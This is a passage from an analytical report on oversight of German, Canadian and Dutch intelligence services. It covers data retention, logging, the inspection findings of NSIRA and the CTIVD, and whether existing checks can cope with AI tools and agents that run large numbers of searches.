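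A separate clause let the BND try out new intelligence methods for four years, including some as intrusive as hacking a computer. Schantz considered this unconstitutional because parliament has to decide on such methods itself. He also criticised a power to compare biometric data, such as faces, with material on the internet. The BND could use this power at the lowest threshold, and could turn to foreign companies whose methods might break German or European law. The Council was to review the BND's use of it every two years. Schantz thought this was not often enough, and the draft did not require the BND to keep the records needed for such a review.

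### More data for the software to analyse

The draft merged the separate rules for foreign traffic and for communications between Germany and other countries. Schantz welcomed the change, partly because it reflects how internet traffic travels.

It also cut the share of network capacity that the BND could monitor from 30% to 15%. The lower limit still allowed extensive monitoring because it was based on capacity rather than actual traffic. Schantz pointed out that even Germany's largest internet exchange usually uses no more than 15% of its capacity. If an exchange could carry 100 terabits a second and actually carried 12, the BND could copy all of its traffic and stay below the limit. The 15% also applied to all networks together, so the BND could concentrate on the ones that interested it most. A limit based on actual traffic on the selected routes would be more meaningful.

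The lowest threshold applied to the metadata of foreign communications, which the BND could analyse whenever necessary to gather foreign intelligence. Schantz considered this threshold too low for data that is so revealing and so easy to analyse automatically.

Purely domestic communications remained off limits in principle, but the draft added exceptions, for example to defend against cyberattacks. It also allowed the BND to keep using some domestic data after disguising people's identities. If the BND used this data to find networks of contacts, the software might well identify people again from their calling patterns, such as calls to the same four relatives every Sunday.

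### One overseer in place of several

The adopted law transfers oversight of both services to the Independent Control Council. Under the government's July draft, the Council would take over the work of the G10 Commission and oversee the BfV as well as the BND, before and after surveillance measures. It would also handle requests from individuals to check whether a service had treated them lawfully.

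The BfDI would no longer supervise the services' intelligence work. At the BfV, it would supervise only matters such as general administration, staff training and the BfV's part in certain official checks.

The government argued that responsibilities had become too fragmented, and that a single body would protect people's rights more effectively and avoid duplication. This argument has some merit, because a dataset can come from an intercepted cable, pass through a filter and end up in an AI system, and an overseer that sees only one of these stages may miss a problem. The BfDI also lacked the power to order the BND to stop an unlawful practice, as its inspections at Bad Aibling showed. The Council's court-like part can make binding decisions, so the change could strengthen oversight of the BfV's databases.

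But those inspections also showed the value of the BfDI's expertise, since its staff had found the flaws in the BND's filter and databases. Görlitz and Schantz both feared that the Council could not replace this expertise. The draft added two members to the Council's court-like part who had to be fully qualified lawyers but did not have to be judges. It did not change the structure of the administrative part, which inspects the services' work. The Council would get some new posts, but Görlitz doubted that these would be enough to cover a second intelligence service, individual complaints and AI.

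Advance control would also have been less strict, because more decisions could have gone to a single member of the Council and, in an emergency, a service could have started a measure before the Council had reviewed it. Görlitz noted that the Council had handled urgent cyber cases by approving measures in advance for a clearly defined group of attacks. That seems a better solution where the BND can foresee the kind of attack, though it would not help with an entirely new one.

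The two opinions differ on the Council's remit. Görlitz wrote that the Council would comprehensively review the legality of the services' work, while Schantz read the draft as limiting it to reviewing the processing of personal data. On Schantz's reading, the Council could examine how an AI system used someone's phone records but might be unable to review an operation that did not involve personal data.

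### Testing the arguments for and against

At the first reading, the government said little about AI and spoke mainly about threats to Germany. Chancellery minister Nina Warken said that Germany had relied too often on its partners for security and was under constant hybrid attack, meaning hostile acts such as sabotage and hacking that fall short of open war. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt wanted the services to be able to prevent attacks as well as report on them. According to Hausding, Warken also said the reform would strengthen legal and parliamentary control.

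The threat is a good reason to let the services analyse data faster, because their staff cannot read everything the services collect. It does not justify the weaker parts of the July draft. The BND could find a saboteur just as well if an employee had to write down why an AI result was credible. Testing the software before use would take time, but it would spare analysts from following up false leads.

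Konstantin von Notz of the Greens agreed that the BND needed new powers to keep up with partner services, but called Dobrindt's plans for domestic intelligence excessive. Clara Bünger of the Left said the coalition was expanding the BfV's powers while weakening oversight. Her criticism of the oversight is too sweeping if it refers to legal powers, since the Council can do more than the BfDI could, but it is more convincing about technical expertise.

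Ulrich Kelber, a former data protection commissioner, made a similar argument in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026). He acknowledged that threats had grown but objected that the government was combining unprecedented powers with weaker rights for those affected, weaker independent oversight and less transparency. He knows the work well but is not a neutral observer of the transfer, because the office he once led is losing its role. The July draft supports his point about transparency. It would exempt all the services' activities from freedom of information requests, making it harder for outsiders to learn which AI systems the services use.

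Three days after the vote, Johannes Buchheim and Paul Harnisch argued in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (2026) that the bill treated a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" that excused it from established requirements for responsible state decision-making. "Zeitenwende", or turning point, is the German term for the change in security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The July draft supports much of this criticism, since most of the safeguards it lacked would not have slowed the services down much.

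They also found it hard to understand why the legislature had restricted the BND and the BfV differently, when the BfV deserved stronger control. The July draft was stricter on the BfV in one respect, because the Council would regularly review its analysis but not the BND's. However, the BfV had to meet only a single, low threshold to retrieve results, while the BND faced graduated conditions.

There is a good case for stricter rules at the BfV because it mostly watches people in Germany, including political groups, whom the German authorities can easily act against. The BND's graduated conditions would therefore suit the BfV at least as well as they suit the BND. Regular review by the Council would also be suitable for the BND.

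## Inspecting access, logs and deletion

Regular reviews achieve little if the reviewers cannot see what is happening inside a service's systems. The BfDI's inspectors visited the Bad Aibling site but had no usable logs. NSIRA in Canada and the CTIVD in the Netherlands have been able to examine the services' systems much more closely. Both found personal data that the services should have destroyed, and the CTIVD also found that staff could open sensitive datasets without valid permission.

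Many of these failures came after the right decision about a dataset. For example, a minister had restricted access to it or CSIS had decided to destroy it, but nobody made sure the decision was fully carried out.

### How reviewers inspect a live system

With direct access, reviewers can log in to a service's systems and search them without relying on its staff. NSIRA had this access at CSIS for its review of the dataset regime. It also read documents, attended briefings and a technical demonstration, and interviewed employees. In a few minor instances CSIS did not hand over everything, but NSIRA could check what CSIS told it against the systems.

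Direct inspection proved useful for the dataset on thousands of Canadians, which CSIS had collected under its ordinary investigative powers. CSIS kept the dataset on a shared drive with controlled access, but NSIRA opened the drive and confirmed that nothing stopped a user from copying the dataset.

The CTIVD began its 2026 review with the services' lists of datasets, policies, requests for permission and the notices they had sent it. It also questioned staff and did its own research in the services' systems. It then chose a risk-based sample of datasets and followed them from technical preparation to deletion.

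A risk-based sample concentrates on cases where something is more likely to have gone wrong, so it is good for finding faults but poor for measuring how common they are. If three of ten risky datasets have overdue reviews, the share among all datasets could be far lower. The CTIVD gave no totals for most of the problems it found, and its report has no classified version that might contain them.

Reviewers also have to look for data that a service should not have. The service's list shows only the datasets it knows about, so reviewers search for traces of files the service believes it has destroyed, such as file names or distinctive entries.

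To check access, reviewers compare the log of searches with the permissions staff held at the time, and can then ask about any search without a matching permission. Interviews help explain what the records leave unclear. NSIRA held four interviews about the first Canadian dataset, on which CSIS had given conflicting accounts.

### Many systems and no central control

The Dutch services' use of bulk datasets has grown considerably. They obtain the data under several legal powers, and more and more departments work with it. Where a dataset is stored can depend on its age, its structure and which service uses it.

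The CTIVD found that nobody had enough central control over these scattered systems. It traced other problems to this, including unrecognised bulk datasets, missed review dates and departments that followed their own, sometimes unlawful, procedures. Some of the systems were also old, which made access harder to control.

During the review, the services began moving datasets to more suitable systems and improving their overview of what they held. The interior and defence ministers warned that this would not be possible for every dataset. They want processes to be centralised where possible and decentralised where the work requires it.

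That seems reasonable, because storing everything in one place has its own risks. One stolen password could expose more data, and the MIVD has good reasons to keep some of its work in separate compartments. A register could still provide central control without moving the data, by recording where each dataset is, who may use it and when its next review is due.

### Staff who could open restricted datasets

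For datasets in the standard access regime, the CTIVD found nothing unlawful. The systems limited access to employees who needed the data for their jobs. The CTIVD also found no sign that the AIVD's security screening unit, which is not allowed to use special powers, had searched datasets that colleagues had obtained with those powers.

The controls on restricted and strictly restricted datasets were inadequate. In certain circumstances, employees could see the data even though their team had no valid permission or nobody had approved the search. Several such cases came to light during the review, involving employees who did not have, or no longer had, a right to the data. The CTIVD judged these cases unlawful.

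The most sensitive data therefore had the weaker protection in practice. The rules themselves may partly explain this, because the stricter regimes add team permissions and approvals for individual searches, which someone must keep up to date and the system must check every time. Stricter rules need better software, and without it they can give a false sense of security.

The services discovered most of the incidents themselves and reported them to the CTIVD. This is to their credit, since employees who expect punishment for a mistake may well hide it. But their reports are weak evidence that there were few incidents, because the logs could not reveal every unauthorised search.

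### Why the logs could not show who was entitled

The logs showed who had retrieved which data, which was enough to investigate a leak but not to detect unauthorised use. The CTIVD could establish only to a limited extent whether the person who made a search had the right authorisation, or whether the service had been right to grant it. It called this careless, a milder criticism than unlawful.

The gap arises because authorisation rules sometimes change and employees move between departments. Unless the service keeps a dated record of these changes, an inspector cannot determine who was allowed to do what on a particular day.

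Suppose a team has permission to use a restricted dataset throughout 2025. Analyst A leaves the team on 31 March, and analyst B joins it on 1 July. In September, an inspector compares the log with the current staff list:

| Search in the log | What the September staff list suggests | What was true on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, 10 March | Not entitled | Entitled |
| Analyst A, 10 April | Not entitled | Not entitled |
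| Analyst B, 10 June | Entitled | Not entitled |
| Analyst B, 10 August | Entitled | Entitled |

The inspector would wrongly accuse analyst A of a breach in March and miss analyst B's breach in June. A computer that had the dates on which the analysts moved could classify all four searches correctly. It could also check every search in the log instead of a sample.

The logs also failed to distinguish between retrieving data and using it further. An employee who looks up a name and closes the file leaves much the same trace as one who copies the name into an investigation, although copying it can affect the person named far more.

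### Following data into intelligence reports

Data lineage, a record that traces a statement in an intelligence report back to its source dataset, would help to fill that gap. If a report states that a suspect uses a certain phone number, the record might show that the number came from a search of a telecoms provider's subscriber list on 3 March.

The CTIVD recommended that the services investigate the latest automated methods for tracing which datasets each report relied on. They would learn which datasets are useful, and could give better reasons for keeping them. If a leaked customer file turned out to contain forged entries, the service could also find and correct every report that relied on it.

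The ministers accepted the recommendation with reservations. They plan to study how to trace each piece of data's contribution through the whole process, and warned that such tracing could require a lot of storage, data centre capacity and money. They also mentioned security requirements, a reasonable concern because a complete record linking reports to their sources would be very valuable to a foreign spy.

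But the CTIVD mainly wanted to know which datasets contribute to reports and which facts in those reports rest on them. The services could start much more simply, for example by having analysts attach a dataset's reference number to each statement that relies on it. This would take little storage and would show how many reports, if any, each dataset had contributed to.

### Reviews that came late or not at all

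The head of a Dutch service must periodically review whether to keep datasets that the service bought or received from informants and foreign partners. The CTIVD found that this review was unlawfully late or missing for several datasets in its sample.

Among the reviews that did take place, the CTIVD found none whose reasoning it could not follow, and some led the services to destroy a dataset. When a review is missed, a service may therefore keep data it would otherwise have destroyed.

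The CTIVD also found that the services place these datasets in the restricted or strictly restricted regime more often than they do datasets obtained by special powers. The data with looser retention rules is therefore more often sensitive. The internal review is the only scheduled check on whether the service still needs this data, so missing one is more serious. The CTIVD recommended basing the rules on how much a dataset intrudes on people's rights, regardless of how the service obtained it.

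The CTIVD can block extensions of the retention period for datasets obtained through special powers. It has not used this power, but the power has still had an effect. In one case the CTIVD told a service that it saw reason to block an extension, and the service withdrew its request and agreed not to keep the data beyond the original period.

The law was unclear about when that period ends for datasets that a service regularly updates. Suppose the AIVD hacks a database and overwrites its copy every month. If the deadline depended on the age of the entries, it would never arrive, because no entry would ever be 18 months old. But if the age of the dataset counted, the AIVD might have to destroy entries it had collected the previous week. The CTIVD and the services agreed to go by the age of the dataset. This is the better choice, because the service can still ask to keep the data but has to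 explain why.

### What remains after deletion

Dutch law distinguishes between removing and destroying data. Removed data goes into an archive from which staff can restore it if necessary, while destruction is permanent.

The Dutch services had no common policy across their systems for deleting data or blocking access to it. Some systems delete data automatically when its retention period ends. In others, staff track the date and block access by hand, and the CTIVD warned that they might do this too late, incompletely or incorrectly.

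Data could also remain in places that analysts never see. Before a dataset goes to investigators, technical staff filter out clearly irrelevant data. The services kept the raw data behind these discarded parts disproportionately long, although only a few employees could access it. They also had no policy for destroying bulk datasets on physical media, such as hard drives, and staff handled these media in different ways after copying the data.

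Technical staff also make a "quickscan" of each new dataset to learn about its contents and structure, and the services keep these scans after destroying the dataset. If a scan includes real entries, the services still hold part of the dataset, but a scan that only lists column headings is harmless and could help an inspector search for leftover copies.

The most serious case was at the MIVD. During the review, it emerged that the service was unlawfully storing data from bulk datasets that nobody was managing. Several datasets had no valid end date. The CTIVD could not establish which datasets were involved, and the MIVD destroyed the data before the review ended.

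Destroying the data ended the intrusion but also removed the best evidence of what had happened. Inspectors could no longer examine the data to find out how sensitive it was or how many people it concerned. It would have been better to seal the data and describe it, without copying personal details, before destroying it.

The services also did not always tell the CTIVD when they had destroyed a dataset. They have since agreed on a procedure for notifying it. But a notice of destruction shows only that the service believes the data is gone, and the Canadian case shows that this belief can be wrong.

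### What NSIRA found in CSIS's systems

CSIS thought it had cleaned up its data before the dataset regime took effect. It listed its holdings in 2018 and 2019, and in September 2019 assured the minister that it had made significant efforts to comply. Two years later, it told NSIRA that it had destroyed all foreign datasets except those awaiting the director's authorisation.

In early 2022 it became clear that this was not true. An employee found a complete foreign dataset that still included information about Canadians. Another found Canadians' records from several foreign datasets, some of which CSIS had supposedly destroyed in full. CSIS had told staff to delete the datasets but not to look for other copies. After these discoveries, it ordered a thorough search, which found considerably more.

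Many of the copies came from an attempt to follow the new law. CSIS would soon have to remove Canadians' records from foreign datasets, so technical analysts had practised finding and extracting them. The exercise produced files of the records that CSIS was meant to delete, and staff saved these files in the corporate repository, where CSIS keeps its general records.

NSIRA searched the repository in October 2022, after CSIS's own search. It found files with tens of thousands of entries of Canadian personal information taken from foreign datasets, as well as information about foreigners that amounted to a dataset. Some of the original datasets had been approved, some were awaiting authorisation, and others no longer existed.

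CSIS said it had kept the records lawfully at the time under "implicit" powers in section 12. It acknowledged that keeping them was contrary to its current obligations, but said it was "unclear if this presents a legal or compliance risk". CSIS still had the data in August 2023.

This is a weak defence. Even if CSIS had created the files lawfully, the dataset regime later required it to remove Canadians' records from foreign datasets. An implicit power is also hard to reconcile with the Federal Court's 2016 judgment on retention.

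NSIRA then searched the operational system, where investigators file their reports. Before the regime began, CSIS had identified reports containing information that would count as a Canadian dataset. It had removed the data from some of them and added a note saying so. But NSIRA found one report that still contained the data and was open to every user of the system. Another report had referred to it as recently as August 2022.

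When NSIRA asked about the report, CSIS replied that it had already destroyed the report and so could not find it. Shortly afterwards, CSIS said it had found the report and was treating the matter as a compliance incident. NSIRA searched again and found a second report containing the same kind of information. A reviewer who relied on written answers would probably have recorded the first report as destroyed and never learned about the second.

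CSIS may have missed so much because it asked employees to search their personal and shared files, a method that works best when the person who made a copy still works there and remembers it. NSIRA searched the central repositories directly.

CSIS's filing practices also continue to create duplicates. An analyst who queries a dataset must attach the results to a report in the operational system and save the report and its attachments again in the corporate repository. More copies can remain on desktop computers and in email folders. NSIRA recommended that CSIS stop making these duplicates. Reviewers need a record of each query, but one stored copy with a link to it would be enough.

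A witness told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that CSIS had to keep datasets under evaluation apart from its other data and that only designated officials could handle them. CSIS's main system for approved datasets limits access to designated employees and logs what they do, but these controls offer little protection once someone saves the same records elsewhere.

### Training, staff and old tools

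NSIRA found that the two mandatory courses for designated employees explained the rules clearly. It criticized the training of other operational staff, who are more likely to come across a dataset first.

The CSIS unit that evaluates and searches datasets had unfilled posts in April and November 2022. Its work required many different tools, which only people with rare technical skills could maintain. NSIRA concluded that CSIS's systems were not designed for using bulk data in compliance with the law. By 2023 CSIS had more resources but had chosen to use them for other collection.

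CSIS acknowledged that its processes were "manual, resource-intensive and subject to error", and said they reflected the complexity of the dataset regime. This explanation is partly convincing, because the law requires many separate steps. But the stray copies had more to do with ordinary filing habits than with the law's complexity, and CSIS could have changed those habits without Parliament's help.

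### What changed in Canada

According to DataGuidance's *Canada* (2024), NSIRA announced its review on 28 March 2024, about 17 months after searching the systems. CSIS agreed to give the Federal Court an uncensored copy but disputed that it was breaking the law. A spokesperson told Global News that planned amendments to the CSIS Act would address ambiguities, errors and inefficiencies in the regime underlying NSIRA's interpretation. Clearer law would help with the dispute over section 12 but not with locating forgotten files in repositories.

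NSIRA's *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024* reports that NSIRA later confirmed, through a technical inspection, that CSIS had deleted certain datasets as recommended. The inspection is much better evidence of deletion than a letter from CSIS would have been. However, NSIRA's public summary does not identify the datasets or the recommendation. NSIRA had asked CSIS to destroy several sets of data, including the dataset on thousands of Canadians and the records from the October 2022 search, so it is unclear which of them CSIS has deleted.

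NSIRA could not have ordered the deletion. Its route to the Federal Court is for unlawful queries and exploitation, and does not clearly cover a file merely left in a repository.

Similar problems came up when NSIRA reviewed how CSIS handles information collected under warrants. NSIRA found that CSIS had kept information without clearly stating its legal authority and had given too little attention to managing data from new kinds of collection. In its *Responses to NSIRA's review*, CSIS rejected the finding about legal authority and described some incorrectly labelled data as an isolated incident that it had corrected. But it agreed that it needed to invest in managing its data.

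The Canadian Press' *CSIS pledges robust review of technologies in response to critical watchdog report* describes NSIRA's broader warning that CSIS would remain at risk of breaking the law until its culture shifted from a narrow focus on collecting data to looking after it properly at every step. This is consistent with the dataset review, in which CSIS put more effort into obtaining data than into knowing where its copies were.

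NSIRA may find it harder to keep making such checks. Its supporting staff took an average of 20 months to complete their work on a review in 2023–24 and 16 months in 2024–25, against a target of 12. NSIRA, which plans to have 85 staff in 2026–27, also expects to lose about 12 by 2028–29 because of budget cuts. Technical inspections would be a poor place to save money, because a few days of searching uncovered information that CSIS's assurances had not revealed for years.

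### What the Dutch ministers plan to fix

The interior and defence ministers accepted most of the CTIVD's 13 recommendations in full or in part. They rejected only the framework for assessing datasets together, and postponed a decision on whether retention rules should still depend on how a service obtained the data.

| Problem | Planned or completed fix | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Access without valid permission | Software that links access to the duration of a permission; more precise control of user rights | Will take a long and sustained effort |
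| Inadequate logs | More extensive logging | Level of detail depends on what is technically feasible |
| Overdue reviews | Services have completed them and now track the dates centrally | None |
| Raw data kept too long | Shorter periods and stricter assessment | Services want to keep some data briefly in case it becomes useful |

Linking access to the duration of a permission should prevent the common mistake of forgetting to switch off access when the permission ends. It will help when somebody changes teams only if the move is also recorded promptly in the software.

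The reservation about logging is reasonable for a detailed record of everything an employee does with the data, but less convincing for changes in permissions. Recording that an analyst left a team on 31 March takes one line of text, although even that may be awkward in older systems. Services should record permission changes first, because without that history more detailed logs would still not show who was entitled to search.

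The ministers justify keeping raw data on the grounds that a foreign partner may later explain an unfamiliar part of it. Staff need the legal department's permission and a further assessment before adding such data to the version that investigators use. This safeguard is sensible, but keeping raw data "briefly" should mean a fixed number of days. Otherwise, the services could keep it indefinitely in the hope of an explanation.

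The ministers set no completion dates for the new access software or the better logs. They promised to update the CTIVD periodically, but the committee will have to test the changes itself to know whether they work.

### A short inspection procedure

The Canadian and Dutch cases suggest the following procedure for an inspector with direct access:

1. Compare the service's list of datasets with its permission requests, purchase records and storage systems. Ask about anything that appears in only one of them.
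2. Choose some datasets because they look risky and others at random. Follow each one from its arrival to its deletion, including any physical media.
3. Obtain dated records of permissions, staff moves and rule changes. Run the whole search log against them and ask staff to explain every search without a matching permission.
4. Use a test account without permission to try to open a restricted dataset. Then use an authorised account to try to copy it to another location.
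5. Pick datasets that the service says it has destroyed. Search repositories, shared drives, email folders and operational reports for their file names, column headings and a few known entries.
6. Ask for the legal authority for keeping each leftover file, and interview the person who saved it. If the service replies that it has already destroyed the file, search again.
7. Have the service seal unlawful data before destroying it. Record what kind of data it was, roughly how many people it concerned and who opened it, then repeat the searches six months later.

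## Whether the existing checks work on AI-driven analysis

An inspector can use a log to review one analyst's searches and ask about unusual ones. AI makes this harder because software can run searches much faster than people can review them. A trained model may also retain some information from data the service has since deleted.

No overseer in Canada, the Netherlands or Germany appears to have published a full review of how an intelligence service uses AI. The main evidence on whether the existing checks would work is therefore the rules and how services have handled simpler software.

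### What the services and their overseers have disclosed

According to a Canadian Press report published by CKOM in January 2026, CSIS planned a pilot early that year to test AI for transcribing audio, translating material and examining documents. It also planned to test a chatbot-style tool for writing, editing and summarising. A spokesperson said that people always review the output and that the AI technologies CSIS considers go through a risk assessment. These uses are modest compared with searching a bulk dataset for unknown suspects, but a summary that leaves out a suspect's denial can still mislead an investigation.

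Less is public about the other services. The CTIVD's 2026 review mentions the use of bulk data to improve models but does not describe the models. The German reform gives the BND explicit powers to use AI, which is good evidence that the BND wants to use it but weaker evidence that it already does.

In October 2025, NSIRA began a wide review, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). NSIRA's chair told the prime minister and 12 other ministers in the notification letter that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI. The review may include inspections of technical systems. NSIRA wants it to provide a baseline for later reviews, so it may not test any single CSIS model in depth. NSIRA's status page, last updated in December 2025, lists the review as in progress.

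The CTIVD has been running an open-ended study of the Dutch services' data systems since September 2023, including automated data analysis and how applications work. According to its annual report for 2024, CTIVD staff discuss progress with the services' chief information officers every quarter. These regular meetings suit a fast-changing technology better than a review every few years, but the public learns less from them than from a report.

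Britain has gone further in deciding what to ask about AI. In March 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of surveillance powers, said it wants to know whether AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate, and how it changes the intrusion on them and on bystanders (IPCO, 2025). Its inspectors base their information gathering on these questions.

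A month later, IPCO's Technical Advisory Panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which lists questions about a model, from the first idea to the use of its results. The aid is not IPCO policy, and IPCO (2025) stressed in its spring newsletter that the aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality.

New Zealand's inspector-general reviewed the use of AI by both of the country's intelligence agencies and found that they had approached it cautiously (Horsley 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*). Neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. He plans to keep monitoring their AI applications and to open further reviews where necessary (IGIS New Zealand, *IGIS work programme 2026-27*).

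In January 2024, Australia's inspector-general opened an inquiry into AI at six agencies (Jessup 2024, *Preliminary Inquiry*). The oversight bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States compare their methods. They discussed AI in London in October 2025 and agreed to keep sharing good practice, according to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. The summary sets out no common standard for AI, and the Dutch and German overseers are not members of the council.

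### When a model outlives its data

When permission to keep a dataset ends, the service must destroy the data. The Canadian and Dutch rules do not appear to settle whether the service must also destroy a model trained on that data.

The harm from keeping a model after deleting its training data depends on what the model learned. If CSIS trained a model on a foreign phone directory to recognise different spellings of a name, the model would mostly learn how spellings vary, so CSIS could keep it without much harm to the people listed. A model trained on leaked emails to summarise messages might reproduce passages from them in response to the right prompt, so part of the intrusion would continue if CSIS deleted the emails but kept the model.

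The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without the deleted data. This is practical for a small model but can be expensive for a large one. A Dutch service that trained a model on hacked data might have to retrain it after 18 months, or after any later year in which it failed to get an extension. Cheaper methods exist for reducing the influence of particular records, but an overseer would need evidence that they had worked.

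One model can also be trained on another's results. The British aid calls such arrangements "model chains" and includes a question on whether the results go straight into training without a person intervening. If a first model flags suspicious travellers and a second is trained on those flags, retraining the first does not correct the second. An overseer therefore needs a record of the datasets and models used to build each new model, much like the data lineage that the CTIVD wants for intelligence reports.

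There is still a case for training on real data. One question in the aid is whether more intrusion during training could mean less intrusion in use. In the earlier example, a passenger profile produced about 5,000 false alarms. If training on real travel records cut these to 500, about 4,500 fewer innocent people would come under suspicion. Before training starts, the service should decide whether such a gain justifies the extra intrusion, while it can still choose invented data or a model that is easy to retrain.

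### Thousands of searches from one instruction

An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal. An analyst might ask one to find out who financed a shipment, and the agent might run 5,000 searches as it followed up leads.

CSIS's queries of foreign and Canadian datasets must be strictly necessary. Suppose an employee gives an AI agent one instruction and it runs 5,000 searches. If each search counts as a query, the employee has to be able to justify all 5,000, most of which they have never seen. If only the instruction counts, the test becomes much easier to meet.

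A series of queries can also turn into exploitation. Looking up the people a suspect has called is a query. If there are 50 of them and an AI agent then looks up each person's calls, it has run 51 searches but may have mapped a network of more than 2,500 people. An analyst could do the same by hand, but would have more time to notice that a simple lookup had become a network analysis.

The Dutch rules for strictly restricted datasets require a team leader to approve a written reason for each search. Approving 5,000 searches would take about 167 hours at two minutes each. The leader would more likely approve the task as a whole, and so lose the chance to refuse individual searches.

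Agents can also weaken access controls. According to the CTIVD, the Dutch services must record which employees are allowed to see which data and enforce those limits in their systems. But an agent may run under its own account, and if that account can open more datasets than the analyst can, the analyst may receive answers from data they have no right to see. An agent should never have wider access than the person instructing it, and the log should link every search to that person and the instruction. It was already hard to tell from the Dutch logs whether human users were entitled to search.

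### How many queries an inspector must check

Suppose one query in 1,000 is improper, perhaps because an employee looked up a neighbour. An inspector who checks a random sample of 100 queries has about a 10% chance of finding an improper one (1 − 0.999^100). For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to check about 3,000.

| Queries checked | Chance of including an improper one | Time at five minutes each |
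|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8 hours |
| 500 | 39% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 250 hours |

These figures apply only if the inspector always recognises an improper query. An inspector who recognises only half of them would need to check about 6,000 queries for the same chance of finding one. The law requires CSIS to make random checks of its own, but these are unlikely to find improper queries if the samples are small.

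The sample size inspectors need depends on the share of queries that are improper and hardly at all on the total number of queries. If AI agents raised a team's output from 1,000 queries a day to 100,000, a sample of 3,000 would work just as well for finding a rate of one improper query in 1,000. But a clean result would be much less reassuring, because that rate would mean 100 improper queries a day instead of one.

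The inspector would have to check about 300,000 queries to be equally confident that the second team makes no more than about one improper query a day. At five minutes per query, that would take one person roughly 12 years of full-time work.

An analyst who misunderstands a permission might run a few bad searches before a colleague notices, while an agent making the same mistake could run thousands in an hour. Inspectors should therefore sample whole tasks as well as individual queries, because one instruction can explain many searches.

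Software can reduce the number of queries an inspector needs to check. Suppose a program flags 1% of a million queries as suspicious, and these 10,000 contain half of the 1,000 improper ones. One in 20 of the flagged queries is then improper, so the inspector needs to check only 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. The inspector would still need a random sample of the rest to learn about the 500 that the program missed.

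### Conclusions that nobody foresaw

Ministers and commissioners mostly approve datasets separately, even though analysts can combine them. Until now, an analyst usually had to think of a combination before trying it. An AI agent with access to 40 datasets could itself choose from 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so nobody could assess them all in advance.

A check at the moment of use would be more realistic. When an AI agent tries to match a list of names with a file of phone locations, the system could pause and require an authorised person's approval. The British aid suggests a similar approach, with questions about sensitive facts a model could infer and whether a person exercises judgement before a result triggers more collection or another AI tool.

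IPCO's interest in the number of people investigated is also relevant here. Lack of staff has always limited surveillance. If a team that could follow up 50 leads a week can now follow up 5,000, each one might look as proportionate as before, while the service intrudes on a hundred times as many people. An overseer who examines individual cases could miss this increase, so services should also report the total number of people investigated.

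### Results that analysts can't explain or don't question

It is doubtful whether a high score from a model counts as one of the objective facts that CSIS needs for an investigation under section 12, particularly if nobody can explain the score. An analyst can still use the score to decide where to look. If the analyst then finds that a passenger shares an address with a known recruiter, that fact supports the suspicion, and a reviewer can check it.

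A model's overall record can't replace such facts. In the passenger example, only 18 of the roughly 5,000 people flagged were travelling to join an armed group, so a flagged passenger had less than a 0.4% chance of being one of them. Knowing that the software is usually right may be enough for translation or sorting, but before a service acts against a person, somebody should be able to give reasons that do not depend on the score.

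CSIS's promise of human review is a reasonable safeguard if the reviewers have enough time and knowledge. If four analysts received 2,000 AI summaries a day, each analyst would have less than a minute per summary, even with no other work. One question in the British aid is whether the volume or speed of results makes human inspection unachievable, and in this example it clearly would.

The analysts who most need machine translation are the least able to notice its mistakes. To check for errors, a linguist would have to translate a sample without seeing the software's version.

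Pressure to work faster could make people more likely to accept an AI tool's answer. CSIS completed 427,100 immigration screenings in 2025 (CSIS 2026), while complaints to NSIRA about CSIS, mostly over screening delays, rose by 290%. CSIS says it does not speed up applications in response to complaints. The AI uses it announced in January do not include screening, but the pressure there shows how strong the temptation to defer to a tool could become.

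Horsley's impression was that both New Zealand agencies understood the need for people to verify AI output. That impression, drawn from documents and interviews, is useful evidence of attitudes but weak evidence of how often staff catch errors. An overseer could measure this by having the service plant 50 false results among the genuine ones. If analysts accepted 20, they would have missed 40% of the planted errors. The test would do little harm as long as the service removed the false results before anyone acted on them.

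### Models from outside suppliers

NSIRA and the CTIVD can inspect the services' own systems, but a supplier may hold the training data and test results elsewhere. An inspector with full access to a service may still be unable to find out whether a translation model was trained on stolen messages or performs badly in a particular dialect.

The British aid includes questions about the assurances a supplier gives on its data, competence and methods, and about whether data could leak back to the supplier when a service adapts a model in-house. These are good questions, but a supplier's assurance is weaker evidence than a test on the service's own material.

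An update can also make an earlier test out of date. For example, an update that improves a model's translations from Russian might make those from Dari worse. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and let the service and its overseer test each version before staff use it. It should also give the overseer access to the relevant records. A service that can't get these terms may be better off with a less capable model that it runs and tests itself.

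### Whether technology-neutral law is enough

There is a case for keeping the present law, because a law can cover AI without mentioning it. New Zealand's intelligence act does not mention AI, and Horsley explains that whether an agency can lawfully use AI depends on what the agency does with it. An agency may test a tool on dummy data without authorisation. If it uses AI to help with covert surveillance in a private place, it needs a warrant for the surveillance, just as it would without AI.

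The Canadian and Dutch rules on data analysis likewise apply whether or not the software uses AI. A law specific to AI would have to define AI, and services could argue about which programs the definition covered, much as CSIS and NSIRA have argued about which data falls under the dataset regime. The definition might also soon be out of date.

Reviewers also have strong powers of access. NSIRA is entitled to all information that the reviewed departments hold, except cabinet confidences. In July 2025 it introduced a shorter kind of review, in which its experts independently analyse one system, application or process. NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) Activity* (2025) announced the first such review and said that it would require access to technical systems. NSIRA could test a model this way without new legislation.

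The case against relying on the existing checks is that many of them, such as the Dutch approval of each search, were designed for analysis at human speed. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner may also approve a foreign dataset without learning that CSIS will later give an AI agent access to it.

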